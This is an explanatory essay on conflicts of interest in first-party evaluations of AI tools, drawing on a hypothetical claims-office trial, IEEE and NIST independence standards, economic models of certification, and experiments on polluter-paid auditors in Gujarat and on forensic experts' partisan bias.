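# Conflicts of interest when organisations evaluate their own AI tools

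## Who tests an AI tool, who sets the pass mark and who benefits

An evaluation of an AI tool is one or more tests of how well the tool does a job and what harm it may cause. Organisations often evaluate tools that they built or already want to use. For example, before releasing a chatbot, an AI company may measure how readily it gives dangerous advice, and a hospital may check a program that predicts infections against its own patients' records. People in this position have a conflict of interest because they can influence an evaluation and have a stake in its result, whether or not they act on that stake.

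Financial auditing, spacecraft software and weapons procurement faced conflicts of interest long before AI did, and all have rules that give some of the checking to a party with no stake in the result. Such a rule is a structural separation. In AI, the organisations that build or buy a tool still do much of the checking, and there are few settled rules on how much of it others should do.

### One office, six roles

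Imagine a government agency whose disability claims office has fallen months behind. The head of the office wants to buy a tool that sorts incoming case files into three trays: urgent, ready to decide, and missing evidence. Her staff pick 400 of last year's files for a trial, choosing ones already in clean digital form because old scans take days to prepare. She sets the pass mark, the score the tool must reach before the office may use it, at 90% agreement with the tray an experienced caseworker chose. Her staff run the trial, and the tool agrees with the caseworkers on 364 files, or 91%. Her deputy puts that figure in a one-page summary, and the head approves the tool for use. Of the 400 files, 24 were urgent, and the tool put nine of those in the wrong tray. The deputy leaves these nine errors out of the summary because the pass mark covers only overall agreement.

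The head of the office is the mission owner, the official responsible for the result the tool should deliver, which here is a shorter backlog. A mission owner therefore probably gains if the agency adopts the tool. Her trial is a first-party evaluation because the organisation that would use the tool ran it. A developer's test of its own product is also first-party. A third-party evaluation comes from an organisation that neither builds nor uses the tool. These labels describe organisations, but a single unit or person within one can have a stake in the result. If the agency's internal audit division had run the trial, it would still have been a first-party evaluation, even though the auditors were not responsible for the backlog.

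Nothing in this account shows misconduct, and the choices could have ordinary explanations: clean files take less work to prepare, 90% is a round number, and busy superiors want one page. A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, so it exists before the first file goes through the tool, whether or not it affects the result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that bias can shape what experts notice and how they present it without conscious intent. Disclosure helps readers judge a conflict of interest but does not remove it. Everyone who wrote *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems, works for Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. The paper discloses this and concedes that readers cannot check the results, because the test material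 is private. This is not evidence that the scores are wrong, but readers have to take them on trust from people with a commercial interest.

The head of the claims office and her staff together held nearly all of six roles: setting the pass mark, choosing and paying the evaluator, running the test, controlling access to the system and its data, controlling publication, and deciding on use. Similarly, Kalkar and colleagues say that the companies that build the most advanced models largely determine what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret it.

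The same test results can count as a pass or a fail, depending on the pass mark. With 24 urgent files in 400, a tool that never marked a file urgent could be right about the other 376, score 94% and pass. An official accountable to claimants for late payments might have required the tool to catch 23 of the 24 urgent files, and it would have failed. Public rules on AI seldom settle such matters. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the voluntary commitments from the Seoul AI summit all call on developers of advanced AI to assess large-scale risks, but leave the methods largely undefined. This gives developers room to choose their own measures.

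If the head of the office had hired a consultancy, people with no backlog would have run the test and chosen the files. But she could still have hired someone else next time.

Evaluators also need access to the tool and to data, and whoever grants it can limit what they find. In the example, the office holds the case files, while the vendor holds the software and knows how it works. A buyer can have as little access as an outsider. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely figures, which impeded later audits.

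Helping to write a test doesn't necessarily give an evaluator control over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. In a joint exercise of government AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record contains no evidence that a Kenyan team ran the models. In the cases that Adan and colleagues coded, evaluators with authority over the design but not the resources never reached more than partial independence. This is partly because their definition of independence requires the ability to run and repeat a test, but the distinction is still useful for any buyer who contributes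 test questions to a vendor's trial.

Publication includes the internal summary as well as any public report. The deputy who wrote the one-page summary in effect decided that the agency's leadership would not hear about nine urgent files. The last role is deciding whether to use the tool. Signing the form is a risk acceptance, which means a decision to use a tool despite its known risks. Senior officials who rely on the summary cannot weigh a fault it leaves out.

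### What engineers mean by independence

Software engineers have worked out a vocabulary for separating some of these roles. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers verification and validation, which means checking that a product meets its specification and that it serves its intended use. The active edition, from IEEE (2024), extends to hardware and whole systems. An annex to an earlier edition, which IEEE (2005) published, defines three kinds of independence:

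- Technical independence: the evaluators took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or check the ones they share.
- Managerial independence: an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the evaluation. It chooses what to test, how and when, and it reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
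- Financial independence: an organisation independent of the developer controls the evaluation budget, so that nobody can divert the money halfway through.

An evaluator can be managed independently of a project but still depend on it for funding. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director. The Shuttle programme did not manage the office but provided part of its funding.

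*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines impartial assessors as free from any "perceived or actual conflicts of interest" over the development, operation or management of the system, or over the finding on whether its safeguards work. The definition covers security and privacy assessments, but the idea could apply to others. Impartial assessors do not judge their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve, or advocate for the organisation that hired them. They may still come from another part of the same organisation. According to NIST, one sign that hired assessors are independent enough is that the system's owner is not directly involved in the contracting. An organisation too small to find impartial assessors can have independent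 experts review the results instead.

| Role | Who held it in the claims office | IEEE's kind of independence | NIST's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the pass mark | Head of the office | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Choosing and paying the evaluator | Head of the office | Financial | System owner stays out of contracting |
| Running the test | Her staff | Technical and managerial | Assessors do not judge their own work |
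| Controlling access | Office for the files, vendor for the software | Technical, in part: evaluators bring their own tools | Outside the definition |
| Controlling publication | Her deputy | Managerial, in part: findings reach management unfiltered | Assessors do not argue the client's case |
| Deciding on use | Head of the office | Outside the definition | A senior official, who may also answer for the mission |

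An evaluation could therefore meet all three of IEEE's conditions while the mission owner still controls the pass mark, the public report and the signature. The financial condition requires independence only from the developer, so the claims office meets it because the vendor did not control the trial's budget. NASA's headquarters used a stricter test in a 1992 letter quoted by the National Academies, which said that the evaluating organisation must be neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software.

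NIST leaves a different gap because the official who authorises a system also decides how independent its assessors need to be, and may be responsible for the mission that the system supports. The head of the claims office, for example, could be that official. NIST also describes an optional joint authorisation, in which a second senior official from the same organisation or another one must also sign. US federal rules separately call for independent review of some AI uses.

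Separating evaluators from developers has drawbacks, which is one reason organisations test their own tools. The National Academies chapter cites the Air Force as saying that the farther its evaluators were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. IEEE accepts an internal team, despite its weaker technical, managerial and financial independence, when the staff's knowledge of the system matters more than objectivity. It also describes an "integrated" form, in which evaluators with their own budget and management work beside the developers and give up some technical independence for quicker feedback. This is the closest match to what AI companies call an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. IEEE uses "embedded" differently, to mean a team of the developer's own staff with minimal independence of any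 kind.

### Developers, buyers and evaluators

The parties to an evaluation have different stakes in it. A developer gains from sales and from an early release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest at the companies that build the most capable models, because a company pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own model is too risky to release. They add that its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. The developer also knows the system best. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts but often cannot see enough of the system to judge the risk.

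A buyer's incentives are more mixed. An organisation that adopts a bad tool has to work with it, which gives it a reason to test honestly that a seller does not have. But whoever approves the tool may not be harmed by its mistakes. In the claims office, the head can report a shorter backlog this year, while claimants wait longer for money because of the nine misplaced files.

Third-party evaluators can also have a stake in the result. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient in order to win repeat business. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets minimum conditions for outsiders who work inside labs: full editorial control over their findings, disclosure and management of conflicts, and no significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. A flat fee meets the payment condition,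 but the evaluator may still be lenient in the hope of a second contract.

### What would count as a changed outcome

Moving a role in an evaluation to another party changes the outcome if it changes the score, reveals a fault that someone would otherwise have missed or kept quiet, delays or stops deployment, or leads to a repair. A new review board, a signed certificate and greater public trust do not count as changes in outcome on their own.

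Suppose that the agency's audit division repeats the trial with 400 files drawn at random, old scans included, and the tool scores 84%. For a score *p* on *n* files, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 1.4 percentage points for the first trial, 1.8 for the second and 2.3 for the difference between them, so a gap of seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the auditors had got 89%, chance could have decided whether the tool was deployed, because it would have failed on a gap of two points, which is about what chance alone produces between two samples of this size.

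Faults and repairs are easier to interpret than delays because someone can check the misplaced files. If the vendor then changes the software, it has probably accepted that the fault was real, despite having the most reason to dispute it. A delay protects claimants if the tool is bad but makes them wait longer if it is good.

Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. NASA's software handbook describes independent reviewers finding faults in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both. These cases show that outside testing can be worthwhile. They are weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because the outsiders brought new methods and a fresh perspective as well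 as having no stake in the result. The claims office example has the same problem. The auditors weren't responsible for the backlog, but they also used different files, and the old scans might account for the whole seven points. To isolate the effect of the stake, the agency would need two equally skilled teams with the same freedom to choose files, with only one team responsible for the backlog.

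## How a stake in the result changes an evaluation

Someone with a stake in an evaluation can push it towards a pass at every stage, from picking the test files to writing the summary, and few of the ways to do this require a false statement. Another tool offered to the claims office illustrates how large the effects can be. It sorts 80% of all the office's files correctly, though nobody there knows that figure. The office plans to test it on 100 files with a pass mark of 84.

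### The arithmetic of a pass

If the office draws the files at random, the score will vary by chance around 80, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. A normal distribution (the bell curve) approximates the spread of scores, so the probability of reaching a pass mark *m* in one test is

*P* = 1 − Φ((*m* − 80)/4)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard errors above the mean. A mark of 84 is one standard error above the tool's true accuracy, and 1 − Φ(1) is about 0.16. A tool that ought to fail therefore passes an honest test about 16% of the time.

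Suppose the office runs *k* independent tests, each on fresh files, and reports only the best result. The tool fails only if it fails every test, so its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *P*)*ᵏ*. With five tests, that is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If the office runs only one test but lowers the mark to 80, the tool has a 50% chance of passing. With five tests and a mark of 80, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

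| What the office counts | Pass mark 84 | Pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 16% | 50% |
| Best of five tests | 58% | 97% |
| All five tests, averaged | 1% | 50% |

In the last row, every test counts, so averaging over 500 files cuts the standard error to 1.8 points and makes a score of 84 very unlikely. The normal approximation treats the score as continuous, while counting whole files gives slightly higher figures for the first two rows (19% and 56%, then 66% and 98%), but the pattern is the same.

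An office that finds some reason to retest after each failure, and stops at the first pass, has the same 58% chance of a pass within five attempts as one that planned five tests from the start. Rerunning the tool on the same 100 files would help the office less, because the scores would be correlated.

### From the choice of files to the final report

Choosing easy files can matter more than retesting or lowering the pass mark. Suppose two thirds of the office's files are clean digital records, which the tool sorts correctly 90% of the time, and the rest are old scans, which it sorts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. But on a test of 100 clean files, its expected score is 90, with a standard error of 3, and it has about a 98% chance of reaching the original pass mark of 84 in a single attempt.

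Product testers have faced a similar problem. According to Stahl and Strausz's *Certification and Market Transparency* (2017), Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised tester of consumer goods, used to order its test items directly from manufacturers, but began buying them off the shelf after finding that manufacturers had manipulated the items.

A developer can also make a test easier by fitting the tool to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena conversations: none, 30% or 70%. On 500 Arena questions, with another AI model as judge, the versions beat the same rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on a general knowledge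 test were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data improved performance on Arena questions but not on general knowledge.

Developers could also withhold bad results. Chatbot Arena let some of them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 versions this way shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Researchers did not have Meta's unpublished scores, so they submitted two identical copies of a model made by the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is within the margin of error, so a developer who could drop the lower score would gain several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This study also has a conflict of interest, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard. The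 Arena case is still informative because it shows that control over publication was enough to bias the scores, even though the developers neither ran the test nor cast the votes.

An evaluator may also soften a report to keep a client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how this works in financial auditing. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and some audit firms offer a cheap first audit in the hope of profitable work later. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. According to the paper, however, there is only indirect evidence that the threat of dismissal makes audits worse, and researchers disagree about whether consulting fees do.

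Some AI evaluators have a similar stake in the result. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a company that sells training data to a developer and also ranks that developer's models has an incentive to design tests that highlight the client's strengths. The paper offers no proof that any particular company has done so.

### Deliberate distortion and unconscious bias

A manager who rereads a borderline answer and decides that it was good enough may sincerely believe it, unlike one who deliberately deletes a failed test. Moore and colleagues argue that auditors rarely set out to deceive and that unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically.

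In the claims office, staff might recheck the 20 files the tool got wrong but not the 80 it got right. They decide that four of the 20 were arguably correct, and the score rises from 80 to 84. Each of the four decisions might be defensible, but rechecking the other 80 files might have turned up just as many lucky guesses. If staff add four points this way every time, the effect is the same as lowering the pass mark to 80, and the tool's chance of passing rises from 16% to 50%.

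Moore and colleagues also argue that people are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. An outsider who only signs off on a developer's report is therefore probably a weaker check than one who writes a separate report. They add that people become committed to their earlier decisions. An auditor might let a doubtful accounting practice pass in the first year, then overlook something slightly worse in the second to avoid admitting the mistake. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client may be covering up the problem together. Evaluators of an AI tool that gets a new version every few months could go through the same steps much faster.

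The two problems need different remedies. Fines and codes of ethics can deter people who know they are cheating, but someone who believes her own slanted judgement has no reason to think they apply to her, and investigators won't find an incriminating email. Moore and colleagues therefore favour changing the situations people work in, for example by making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule. Holding evaluators accountable can backfire if they answer to a boss or client whose wishes they know, since they will tend to find reasons to agree. It works better when they answer to experts whom they respect and whose views they can't guess. Even then, someone has to act on the criticism. Leaders of the audit firm Arthur Andersen overruled recommendations on Enron, the energy company that later collapsed, from the firm's internal professional standards group.

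One critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The disagreement is partly about who has to prove their case, since audit records alone can rarely show what an auditor believed. Experiments can give better evidence of belief. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's private judgements matched their slanted public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

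### When independence is worth the lost access

Developers may be biased when they evaluate their own models, but they also know the models better than outsiders do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some developers claim to evaluate their own models more successfully because they know how to write prompts that bring out better performance. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because an outsider who fails to bring out such an ability may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

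A simple calculation can weigh knowledge against candour. Suppose that an evaluator finds a share *d* of a tool's faults and reports a share *r* of those. The share that comes out is *d* × *r*. An insider who finds 90% of the faults and reports half of them brings out 45%. An outsider who finds 40% and reports them all brings out 40%, so the insider does better despite hiding half of what she found. In general, if the insider's figures are *d*₁ and *r*₁ and the outsider's are *d*₂ and *r*₂, the outsider brings out more when

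*d*₂/*d*₁ > *r*₁/*r*₂

Independence is worth the lost access when the outsider's limited access reduces the number of faults found by a smaller proportion than the insider's withholding reduces the number reported. Here *d*₂/*d*₁ is 0.44, so the outsider would do better only if the insider reported less than 44% of the faults she found.

This counts all faults equally, which probably makes the insider look better than she should, since people have the most reason to hide the worst faults. Suppose that 10 of 100 faults are serious and do ten units of harm each, while the other 90 do one unit each. The insider finds nine serious faults and 81 minor ones, but the 45 she reports are all minor. They account for 45 of the 190 units of harm, or 24%. The outsider finds and reports four serious faults and 36 minor ones, which account for 76 units, or 40%.

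On the other hand, the insider may repair faults that she never reports. How much the tool improves depends on how many of the 90% she gets fixed, but someone else deciding whether to use the tool as it is can consider only the faults she reports. This is a good reason to let developers test freely during development without relying on those tests for approval.

An organisation can also use both an insider and an outsider. If the outsider's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the insider reported it, together they reveal 1 − (0.55 × 0.60), or 67%, of the faults. The gain is smaller if the outsider mostly finds faults that the insider has already reported.

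Insiders may share less with outsiders they expect to be tough, whereas the discussion so far has treated the outsider's access as fixed. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) model this problem for company boards, which both advise and monitor the chief executive. Sharing information gets her better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule her. She therefore withholds information from a board that is too independent, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one.

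The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose that, as the evaluator moves from full insider to full outsider, the share of faults found falls steadily from 90% to 40%, while the share of those faults reported rises steadily from 50% to 100%. An evaluator two fifths of the way along does best, finding 70% of the faults and reporting 70% of those, which is 49% of all faults. The steady rates of change are only an assumption, but the example shows how a partly independent evaluator could do better than either extreme.

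Adams and Ferreira also consider assigning advice and monitoring to separate boards, so that a chief executive can speak openly to her advisers. For AI, the equivalent might be one outside team that helps the developer find faults and another that judges the finished tool. Another factor in *Biased Boards* is whether the board can commit in advance to how it will respond to what the chief executive reports. A law could also compel developers to give outsiders access. An outsider with the insider's access and skill, and no reason to hide anything, would bring out 90%. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the milder measure of letting evaluators report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a developer can't get a better result by withholding information.

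### What economic models add

Even honest and complete results can mislead if an interested party decides when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a party that pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. A separate evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. All results are public.

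Suppose that 30 of 100 tools are good, and that a buyer gains as much from a good tool as it loses from a bad one. The buyer will therefore approve any tool that is at least 50% likely to be good. If testing is free and instant, each seller keeps testing until the results either make its tool 50% likely to be good or show that it is bad. The buyer ends up approving all 30 good tools and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Although the buyer has seen every result and interpreted each correctly, its gains and losses cancel out, so it is no better off than if it had rejected every tool.

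A pass mark set in advance can prevent this. Henry and Ottaviani find that when testing is free and instant, an evaluator who commits to a pass mark before the research starts can get full information and make no errors. When testing costs money, the evaluator should not set the mark too high, because the developer may give up on a good product. An evaluator who can keep asking for more evidence tends to demand too much, since someone else pays for it. Committing to a somewhat lower mark leaves both the evaluator and the developer better off.

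In the same model, society can do better by letting the developer decide when to stop testing and ask for approval, if tests are expensive enough or delay does enough harm. Society then approves more bad products but loses fewer good ones. On this reasoning, the case for outside control is strongest for cheap automated tests and weaker for long field trials. But the result holds only if the developer can't hide evidence, and in AI evaluations it often can.

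Other work suggests that an evaluator with a stake can be useful if someone else has the opposite stake. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider people whose rewards depend on the decision that follows from their research. For example, the agency might ask one analyst to look for reasons both for and against buying a tool, and reward her only if her findings change its plans. Once she has found a strong reason to buy, she has nothing to gain from finding an equally strong reason not to. *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) explains that conflicting pieces of information cancel each other out, so it is better to have two agents who each look for one side. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, finds that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial experts.

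In AI, a red team (a group assigned to find ways a system fails or can be misused) could argue against a tool while its developer argues for it. Kalkar and colleagues, however, say that evaluators should not earn more for finding more failures. That is sensible when everyone relies on a single evaluator, because such pay would encourage exaggeration. An advocate is safer when the other side can reply and the evidence is easy to check, as with a misplaced file.

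Certifiers can also have a stake in the result, depending on who pays them. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model agencies that rate investments for the companies selling them. A seller sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published, so agencies have a reason to inflate ratings. They avoid doing so if the damage to their reputation would cost them more than the fee. They inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely to expose a bad rating.

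Competition can make things worse, because sellers can shop around for a good rating. Suppose each agency is honest but mistakenly gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. If the seller goes to two agencies that err independently, the chance of getting at least one good rating rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Bolton and colleagues find that paying agencies before they rate an investment removes their incentive to inflate the rating, but that only compulsory disclosure of every rating stops the shopping. Paying in advance may also give agencies less reason to work carefully, so someone may need to oversee their methods.

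Stahl and Strausz reach a more favourable conclusion about payment by sellers. In their model, certifiers always tell the truth and sellers of good products buy certificates to prove their quality, so buyers can treat a missing certificate as a warning. When buyers pay instead, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, and the certifier profits from keeping them unsure about quality because uncertain buyers order more checks. But Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out the risk that sellers influence certifiers, which is the main worry in AI. Their result also requires buyers to notice that a certificate is missing, and buyers can infer little from its absence if hardly any AI tools have one.

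Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves attention, but they do not recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue, with inconclusive results. This dependence made the market more concentrated in a version with simple rules, though that result could easily have been chance, and less concentrated in a version with language models, which had a sample of only two.

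### Predictions for each role

These arguments lead to different predictions for each of the six roles. In each case in the table, someone without a stake takes one role and the mission owner keeps the other five. The percentages come from the worked examples above.

| Role that moves | Predicted effect | What the mission owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the pass mark | With the best of five tests, the weak tool passes 58% of the time instead of 97% | Retest, or choose easy files |
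| Choosing and paying the evaluator | Less softening, and no shopping for a lenient evaluator | Restrict access, or keep the report private |
| Running the test | Fewer generous readings, but more faults come out only if the gain in candour exceeds the loss of knowledge | Restrict access |
| Controlling access | An outsider with an insider's skill finds up to 90% of faults instead of 40% | Keep the report private |
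| Controlling publication | If all five tests count, the weak tool passes 1% of the time instead of 58% at a mark of 84 | Lower the mark, or choose easy files |
| Deciding on use | Little change if the owner still controls the evidence | Stop testing when the results look good |

Transferring two of the owner's roles to someone else can lower the weak tool's chance of passing far more than transferring either alone. If the owner lowers the pass mark from 84 to 80 and reports only the best of five tests, the weak tool has a 97% chance of passing. That chance falls to 58% if someone else restores the mark to 84, to 50% if someone else publishes and averages all five tests but the mark stays at 80, and to 1% if both happen. But this works only if the test files are a fair sample. If the owner can still restrict the tests to clean files, the tool is almost certain to pass even when all five are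 averaged.

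## Randomised experiments on evaluators with a stake

The largest experiment on evaluators who depend on the organisations they evaluate involved industrial plants in Gujarat, India. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered certain highly polluting plants to send the pollution regulator an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and air emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of the plants in two regions, choosing the plants at random.

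The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

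### The reform and its results

The experiment covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old system and 233 came under a new one with four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot.
- Central payment: a fund raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
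- Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks (their typical spread). They averaged these figures across pollutants, so an auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks would score zero. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

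Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. They put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. Real pollution levels varied widely, so auditors had probably made up many of the readings in the band. Across all pollutants, the paper's estimates imply the following shares of readings within the legal limits:

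| Source of the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall effect, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

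The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. These plants were the most likely to be penalised if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or disconnected the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

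### What the experiment can say about each part

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not that independent payment or random assignment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Auditors could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring them business if they were not randomly assigned.

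There is some weaker evidence about individual parts:

| Part of the reform | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Central payment | None, although extra income alone does not explain the results |
| Back-checks | Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check |
| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began |

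The evidence on income comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. They were less likely to report that a plant met the limits when they worked under the new system. If extra money had just given firms the means to do better work, their reports should have improved under both systems. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest firms. The evidence on bonuses is weaker, because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time and something else might have changed that season.

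The reform reassigned only the choice and payment of the evaluator, out of the six roles in an evaluation, and added a second measurement. The legal limits stayed the same, so the experiment did not test who should set a pass mark. Plants also knew when their auditors were coming and could have run cleaner that day. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund would copy only one part of the package unless they also included random assignment and back-checks. The study lasted only two years, and the results might fade over a longer period, for example if plants found ways to win over the back-checkers.

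### Experts who knew which side had hired them

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their figures were false. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues instead studied people who thought they were being objective, which required deceiving them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The experts attended a free training course and returned three weeks later for what they thought was a real consultation. A lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. They all scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that it was an experiment.

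The experts used two common instruments. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies heavily on the expert's judgement, while the Static-99R is a more standardised measure of the risk of reoffending. On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference on either instrument was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time (Φ(0.85/√2)), compared with 50% without bias.

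The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts who might face each other in court. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher, which should happen less than 3% of the time by chance. The Static-99R showed a similar but smaller effect. An expert's experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders made no difference. Afterwards, the researchers sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias. Older experts named younger ones, newcomers named experienced ones, and public-sector experts named private practitioners. But not every expert was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

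Random assignment rules out some other explanations for partisan testimony. In real cases, lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, and experts may pick sides. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that 18 would take death penalty cases only from the defence, while none would take them only from the prosecution. These 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. When clients and experts can choose each other, the total bias may therefore be larger than the experiment suggests. The same could happen if an AI vendor hires evaluators who already admire its product.

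The experiment does not show why the experts took sides. The lawyer's talk also differed between the two groups, so experts may have felt loyal to their client or may have been swayed by hearing one side of the case first. If the second explanation is right, AI evaluators whose first briefing on a tool comes from its vendor could also be biased, even if someone else pays them.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. They randomly told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Who hired the participants did not significantly affect how credible they found the allegation (*p* = 0.060, where values below 0.05 conventionally count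 as significant), but it did affect which evidence they found most compelling (*p* = 0.047). These two results are almost equally strong, so they don't show that hiring biased one judgement but not the other. Of two earlier studies they cite that used the same letters from lawyers, only one found the bias.

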